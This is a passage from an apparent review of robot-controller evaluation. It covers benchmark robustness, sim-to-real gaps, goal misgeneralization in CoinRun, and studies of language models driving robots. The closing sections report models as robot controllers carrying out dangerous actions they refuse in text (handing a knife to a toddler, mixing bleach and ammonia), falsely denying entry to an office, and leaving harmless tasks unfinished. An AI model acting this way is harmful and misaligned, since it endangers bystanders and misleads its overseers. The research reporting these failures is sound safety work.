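| Change | Alone, five policies | In combinations, five policies | Alone, LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different fit | 70–88% | 9–13% | 12% |
| Receiver blocked | 15–21% | 60–81% | 97% |
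| Object dropped | 18–65% | 0–23% | 1% |

The strangest result is in the second row. With the receiver blocked, also displacing the robot's joints made the task much easier for OpenVLA-OFT, when it should if anything have made it harder. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60.0% of episodes with both changes, close to its 62.9% with the displaced joints alone. In the third row, restating the instruction had almost no effect on π0.5 by itself, but when the object also dropped, it reduced success from 65.3% to 17.5%.

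LingBot-VA did not take part in the combined tests, but its results for the single changes resemble the other policies' results for the combinations. In all three rows, this may be because the combined runs and LingBot-VA's runs used one version of the changes, while the other policies' single-change runs used another. Some changes must have had more than one version, since the reviewers corrected them between rounds. This explanation is only an inference from the scores, and LingBot-VA could just be an unusual policy. But until someone reruns the single and combined changes with the same files, these results are poor evidence that robustness to single changes fails to carry over to combinations.

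Other combinations of changes gave no sign of a problem beyond the effects of each change alone. With a resized object and a new table texture, π0.5 succeeded in 80.8% of episodes, slightly more than the 76% expected if the two changes caused failures independently. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 82.5%, slightly less than the expected 85%.

### A general-purpose model with notes and more time

None of the 17 policies is a general-purpose AI model. Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 12 robot benchmarks in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* The model's weights stayed fixed. It used camera images and measurements from the robot to choose a movement, then checked the outcome before choosing the next one.

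One of the benchmarks was LIBERO-PRO, a 2025 predecessor of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* that changes the same family of tabletop tasks before the episode begins. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 786 of 800 episodes (98.3%), and in 794 (99.3%) when allowed up to ten times as many steps. π0.5 succeeds more than 90% of the time on the ordinary tasks but averages about 11% on LIBERO-PRO.

However, the two models were tested under different conditions. GPT-6 Astra had access to written notes for each task, drawn from earlier exploration of the same changed versions, so the changes were not new to the system as a whole. The notes included strategies and ways to recover from mistakes, but no object coordinates, recorded movements or results from the test episodes. The standard limit was also generous, at 100 rounds of decisions or 10,000 steps, which is more than eight minutes of movement at 20 steps a second. The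 simulator paused while the model computed its next decision, and an average episode took between 13 and 28 minutes, depending on the group of tasks.

On the other benchmarks, the notes and the extra steps sometimes made a large difference. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, notes based on demonstrations raised success from 70.8% to 90.8%. On RoboDojo, a benchmark for a two-armed robot, allowing ten times as many steps raised success from 27.6% to 81.9%. Of RoboDojo's five groups of tasks, the model scored lowest on the one without its own demonstrations, where it had to rely on notes from the other four. On RoboLab, which provides no training data, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 57.1% of episodes, or 69.2% with the extra steps. Both rates were still higher than the best published result of 42.9%.

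Extra steps help because the model can detect a failed attempt and try something else. In one task, it switched to approaching from the side, tested its grip with a small lift, and finished after the standard step limit. Extra steps don't help when the failure can't be undone, such as when a cup tips over and spills its liquid.

Cai and colleagues did not run GPT-6 Astra on *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, so its LIBERO-PRO score doesn't show how it would handle that benchmark's runtime changes.

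### Physical robots and a world that keeps moving

Cai and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra control of eight physical robots, without demonstrations of the tasks. It received human-written descriptions of the robot and, in some cases, advice about the task, such as where to grip an object. Most trials had a 60-minute limit.

| Physical task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
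| Folding cloth on one robot arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigation and search with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

These samples are small, so eleven failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%. But the gap between placing rigid objects and inserting plugs is far too large to be due to chance.

The model sometimes responded well to unexpected situations. It made a new plan when contact moved the bowl meant to receive an object. When a two-armed robot had to put a flower into a vase, the wrist camera on the arm holding the flower didn't show the mouth of the vase, so the model moved the free arm until its camera did. The attempt failed on a single-arm robot, which had no second wrist camera to move.

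Its success could also depend on what people had prepared. With one pair of robotic hands, it failed all three grasping trials, then succeeded in three out of three after someone wrote a set of basic grasping movements for it.

Physical robots can't always take longer in order to succeed, as the simulated ones did. Repeated attempts heated one robot hand to 62 °C, the limit the model had set, and an overheated torso ended both trials of another task. A plug-insertion attempt could end in a collision fault that the model couldn't clear. When the model controlled a humanoid robot, it spent about 90% of each run thinking.

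To include decision time in the test, the researchers built a simulated apartment in which the clock keeps running while the model computes its next action. GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to turn off a burner once an egg had set, but it did so about 90 seconds late, when the egg had already charred. It also left a refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit, and let a sink overflow because it kept pushing the tap instead of turning it. These are only a few selected episodes with no success rate, but they show that conditions can change while a controller is computing its next action, which a simulator that pauses for the controller would hide.

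### Five practice episodes, then ten new scenes

A newer test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026), has general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints on ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model gets five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene, and keeps only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. Each evaluation run starts from a fresh copy of the files, so nothing carries over between evaluation scenes.

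| Model | Full successes in 100 episodes | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

The models' success varied widely by task. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to the goal without moving a package. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. The models seem to lack the basic skill for the laundry task, unless the simulated task is itself close to impossible. Unfamiliar rooms alone can't explain the failure, since a model that had already mastered the task should have managed at least one item in some new scene.

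The design lets models adapt by taking notes, but the scores alone don't show how much the notes helped. A model might have done equally well in the new scenes without any practice, and checking this would require a comparison run without its notes. The scenes also vary within both the practice and evaluation sets. If both sets come from the same range of rooms and lighting, Artificial Analysis is measuring interpolation, even though the evaluation rooms are new to the models.

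## What can a controller that passes every stage still get wrong?

A controller can pass every stage of a suite, over enough trials to rule out luck, and still fail in use. The suite may omit the change that matters, or the simulator may model it inaccurately. The controller may also have trained on the test, learned the wrong goal, or behaved well only in the evaluators' format.

### Changes that nobody listed

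The rule u = −x brings x to zero for every motor strength b between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose that each reading of x now arrives one step late. The rule then responds to the previous position, so

x(t+1) = x(t) − b·x(t−1).

If the system starts at rest at x = 1, the error still dies away at b = 0.5. At b = 1, the middle of the training range, x cycles through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 forever. At b = 1.5, the error is almost ten times its starting size after ten steps. The controller that estimates b does even worse. The reading hasn't changed yet after its first command, so it estimates b as zero and has to divide by zero to compute the next command. A suite that varied only motor strength and wind would miss both failures, however many values it included.

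Controllers sometimes cope with changes that nobody planned for, as the Rapid Motor Adaptation robot did on the oily sheet. Training on a wide range of friction probably helped it. Such successes are a reason for optimism about unlisted changes that resemble listed ones, but we can't use them to bound the failure rate under other changes.

### What a guarantee covers

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, derived such a limit for new environments that come from the same source as the training environments. Their method trains on N environments drawn at random from a distribution that nobody needs to be able to describe. It produces a probability distribution Q over controllers, from which the robot draws one. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) gives a bound of this type that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

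average failure in new environments ≤ average failure in the N environments + √[(KL(Q‖M) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N].

M is a distribution over controllers that the designer chooses before seeing the environments, and KL measures how far Q departs from M. The penalty is therefore small when there are many environments and training leaves Q close to M.

With 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, Majumdar and colleagues could guarantee that a ground robot would avoid collisions in at least 87.9% of new courses on average. The guarantee for a drone was 88.6%, and the drone completed 18 of 20 physical test flights.

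The 87.9% guarantee is an average over courses, so a robot could meet it and still crash in every course with a glass wall, provided that such courses were rare in the distribution. The guarantee also applies only if the new courses come from that same distribution, a condition that *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) stresses in its review of these methods.

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* relaxes this condition by adding √(ρ/2) to the bound, where ρ is the largest KL divergence allowed between the test and training distributions. Suppose b is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 in training, and the test uses only the upper half of that range. The divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, which adds 59 percentage points to the bound on the failure rate. If the test uses only values above 1.5, which never occurred in training, the divergence is infinite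 and the bound guarantees nothing.

Extrapolation therefore needs an assumption about how performance changes outside the training range, such as smoothness. The bound in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) includes a term L × d, where d is the distance between the two distributions and L limits how fast the loss can change per unit of distance. But L is hard to know. For u = −x, the error after ten steps is |1 − b|¹⁰, which changes by at most about 0.02 per unit of b within the training range. An evaluator who used that slope as L would predict an error of at most 0.013 at b = 2.1. The actual error is 2.6, because the slope there is about 1,200 times steeper. For linear systems, the stability margin and the ν-gap can replace L, but most neural controllers have no such margin available.

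A guarantee can also lapse when the controller changes. Conformal methods record the errors from a set of calibration runs and set a threshold that later errors will rarely exceed. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that the threshold is valid only for the controller that produced those runs. An updated controller acts differently and so encounters different situations. The paper therefore adds a term for how much the update can increase the errors. A robot that rewrites its own weights during use would need a similar term.

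### When the simulator is wrong

Comparing stages cannot reveal a simulator error that every stage shares. Training by trial and error reinforces whatever works in the simulator, including behavior that exploits such an error. For example, if a simulated wall just behind the target stops dead anything that hits it, the fastest solution is to drive into the wall at full speed. Training may well find this solution, but a real robot would bounce off. A controller can also depend on an error without exploiting it. If the real motor ignores commands smaller than 0.1 but the simulated one obeys them all, a real robot using the rule u = −x can stall up to 0.1 from the target.

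Some evaluators replace the physics program with a world model, a network that generates video of what the robot's actions would lead to. In one case from the WorldOracle benchmark, a real arm missed a piece of fruit but the generated video showed the gripper lifting it (O’Shei, 2026, *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps*). Seven leading world models regularly made this kind of error. One of them, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but 45.4 for the object it was handling. O’Shei attributes the errors to training on demonstrations, which mostly succeed. If so, world models will tend to overrate controllers.

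Success rates in physics simulators can be much higher or lower than on real robots. *Agentic RSR* (2026) compared methods for programming robots on 18 tasks, and *SimFoundry* (2026) compared learned policies on tasks such as stacking dishes.

| Controller and task | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies, 18 tasks | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Agentic RSR, 18 tasks | 55.6% | 44.4% |
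| π0, stacking dishes | 34% | 100% |
| π0.5, stacking dishes | 64% | 100% |
| GR00T N1.6, stacking dishes | 0% | 40% |

A simulator with the wrong success rates can still be useful if it ranks controllers correctly. For stacking dishes, the simulated and physical success rates have a correlation of 0.88, but this is based on only three policies, and three unrelated pairs of scores would have a correlation at least that high about 15% of the time. π0.5 also beat π0 by 30 points in simulation, although both succeeded every time on the real robot.

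*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) made a broader comparison covering five policies, nine tasks and three simulators. The table shows how well each simulator's ranking of the policies matched their ranking in physical tests. A value of 1 means the two rankings had the same order, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Simulator | Visual changes | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
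|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena perfectly reproduced how the policies ranked in physical tests when instructions were reworded, but not at all when visual conditions changed, so a simulator that is reliable for one stage may be useless for another. These figures are also uncertain. Two random rankings of five policies would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time, and each policy had only about 45 physical runs per kind of change, so each success rate has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points.

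The hardest changes also differed between simulators. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most. In VLA-Arena, layout changes reduced it far more than unfamiliar objects did, so a developer who relied on VLA-Arena might have worked on the wrong weakness.

Simulators that researchers fit closely to one physical setup seem to predict physical results better. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), the correlation between simulated and physical success rates was never below 0.897. *R2S-Eval* (2026) found the same overall order of policies in simulated and physical tests, but cautions that this doesn't mean the policies behaved the same way in both. Comparing simulated results with physical ones takes a lot of work. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a benchmark that turns robot videos into simulated scenes, made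 this comparison for only three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate.

How well a controller transfers from simulation to a real robot also depends on the task. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) writes that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and the controller worked on the real robot without changes, but that this approach works less well for many other tasks.

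Evaluators can correct a flawed simulator's results with a small number of physical trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) recreates each physical trial in simulation, subtracts the simulated result from the real one, and adds the average difference to the average from a much larger set of simulated trials. Suppose a controller succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 matched pairs, it succeeds 82% of the time in simulation and 62% of the time on the real robot. The corrected estimate is 80 − 20 = 60%.

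This method needed 20% to 25% fewer physical trials than physical testing alone to reach similar precision. The reduction depends on the simulator correctly predicting which scenes cause failures, because otherwise the paired differences vary too much to be useful. Like the earlier guarantee, the result applies only to the distribution of environments that the evaluators sampled.

### When the suite becomes a training target

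Once evaluators publish a suite, developers can train on the kinds of change it tests. In the motor example, they could extend the training range to b = 2.1, and training might then produce u = −0.77x. This rule passes the extrapolation test at 2.1, but it fails when b exceeds about 2.6. Because 2.1 is now within the training range, the test measures interpolation, and passing it is weaker evidence than before that the controller can handle stronger motors.

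OpenVLA-OFT+ coped with the LIBERO-Plus camera changes it had trained for but usually failed under the static camera shift in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. Training on likely changes is still good engineering, and a buyer whose robots will face exactly those changes should want it. But the resulting score isn't evidence of how the controller will handle unfamiliar conditions.

Making simulated results match physical ones more closely can conflict with keeping the test conditions out of training. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* trained each policy briefly on simulator data from the target evaluation distribution. The average rank correlation with the physical results rose from 0.70 to 0.875, but the simulated conditions were no longer new to the policies. The paper warns that too much of this training can hide how well a policy generalises.

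A hidden test set prevents teams from training on it directly, but each score they receive still reveals some information about the test. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a controller, each with a true success rate of 50%, to a hidden test of 100 episodes. The best version will score about 59% on average through luck alone. Limiting submissions reduces this problem, as does retesting the chosen version on new episodes.

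Generating new environments for every test makes memorisation useless. In OpenAI's tests with the platform game CoinRun, the agent that never saw the same training level twice did best on new levels. But new levels still share whatever the generator keeps constant, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun.

A third remedy is adversarial search, in which a program looks for conditions that make the controller fail. With the rule u = −x, a search over b from −1 to 2.1 would soon find the failure with a reversed motor. Each attempt on a physical robot is expensive, so some methods predict failures instead of running the controller. Badithela and colleagues note that such predictions have agreed well with physical tests about which environmental changes do the most harm.

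Search is probably the best of the three at finding severe failures within a known set of variables, but it can't find the delayed reading unless someone has made delay a variable. It may also return impossible tests, such as b = 0, or failures caused by simulator bugs. Because the search looks for failures, the share of failures in its results doesn't estimate the failure rate in use. It would be sensible to use search during development and run the final test on fresh environments, with some of the generator's settings held back from developers.

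### The coin at the end of the level

A controller can also keep its skills under new conditions while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

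They call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. To see what the agent was pursuing, they let it pass through the wall at the end. It kept going right in all 114 cases, so its target was neither the coin nor the wall. The same training run also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and the coin's presence had no clear effect on them.

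In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. During training, looking for the line and looking for the yellow object would have earned the same reward.

A success rate can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and then moved the coin. The agent still got it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent would pick up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. Most of the apparent success was therefore accidental, and the paper suggests that the remaining difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

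A suite that always keeps the coin at the end can't detect the problem, however many other things it varies. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right would do the same thing in every level and get the same score. Adding more enemies, new backgrounds and stronger gravity would test how well they run and jump, but only a stage with the coin somewhere else can show which agent is which. Similarly, some robot policies in the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests reached for an object's usual place after the object was moved, which no test with the object in its usual place could have revealed.

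In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find it anywhere. But in a related maze experiment, where the goal was a piece of cheese always placed in a region around the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until that region was quite large.

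These fixes require someone to know which cue to separate from the goal. The cue is obvious in hindsight for the coin, but a robot that always loads blue plates into a dishwasher at the end of the evening could learn to rely on the colour, the position or the time of day.

A small network that moves right may have a goal, or it may just have a habit. Langosco and colleagues test for a goal by asking whether the agent's path is more probable if it was maximising some reward than if it was following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 7% for one that had only memorised a route. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes impractical in complex environments. The distinction matters to an evaluator because a competent controller with the wrong target can get much further,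 and do more damage, than one that falls over.

### From text to robot control

A general-purpose model can also pass its safety tests and still behave badly as a robot controller, because most of those tests use text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but did much worse as robot controllers. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had.

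The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they caution that the results don't reflect real-world failure rates. They conclude that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how safe a model will be when it controls a robot.

They found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. A model that doesn't recognise the toddler needs better perception, but one that recognises both the child and the knife and still delivers the knife has a problem other than perception. Perception alone can't explain the denials either, because the model at least suspected the truth.

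Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*. They gave seven models harmful tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in water, and changed only the interface.

| Interface | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Text, with a user asking for instructions | 73% |
| Text, with the model told that it controls a robot | 84% |
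| Writing a program for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Moving the simulated grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |

On the physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials with gripper control, so the simulation predicted this result well.

Giving the models a list of the objects barely changed the overall rate, so failure to identify objects can't be the main explanation. With the list, the models refused the power bank task in 68 of 70 text samples but never refused it when controlling the robot. In the transcripts, some models misidentified an object, and GPT-6 Sol never recognised a doll as a doll. Others identified the objects but didn't infer the danger. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials, and in 18 of those 21 it still tried to pour them together.

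Sun and colleagues attribute a third kind of failure to alignment, meaning that the model understood the action and didn't judge it wrong. Their example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused every text request to stab the doll but, when controlling the real robot, identified the doll and then stabbed it in three attempts. This is debatable as evidence of bad values, because stabbing a doll does no real harm. It is better evidence that a model's refusal in text doesn't predict what it will do with a robot.

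*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) uses the term "reasoning-action misalignment" for cases in which a robot's reasoning and behaviour disagree. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found many such cases in eleven tasks where the instruction is harmless but the scene is dangerous. In one task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that mixing two liquids would release chlorine gas, then poured them together and mentioned the gas in its report. Across all six models, the output or reasoning flagged the hazard before 73% of unsafe episodes.

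The rate of unsafe actions in these tasks rose from 14% in chat to 47% in simulated robot control, but the whole increase came from three open-weight models. One of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase. But every model in the study by Sun and colleagues, including GPT-6 Astra, refused less often when controlling a robot. The two studies used different hazards, instructions and ways of controlling the robot, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

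A staged suite that scores only task completion would count many of these failures as successes. A controller that brought the knife quickly, in poor light and with a weakened motor, would get full marks. If the suite counted only unsafe actions, a model could score well by refusing everything. Alt therefore included harmless versions of the same tasks. When controlling a robot, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra left 20% and 28% of these unfinished, compared with 9% to 12% for the other four models, although some tasks went unfinished after a failed movement rather than a refusal.
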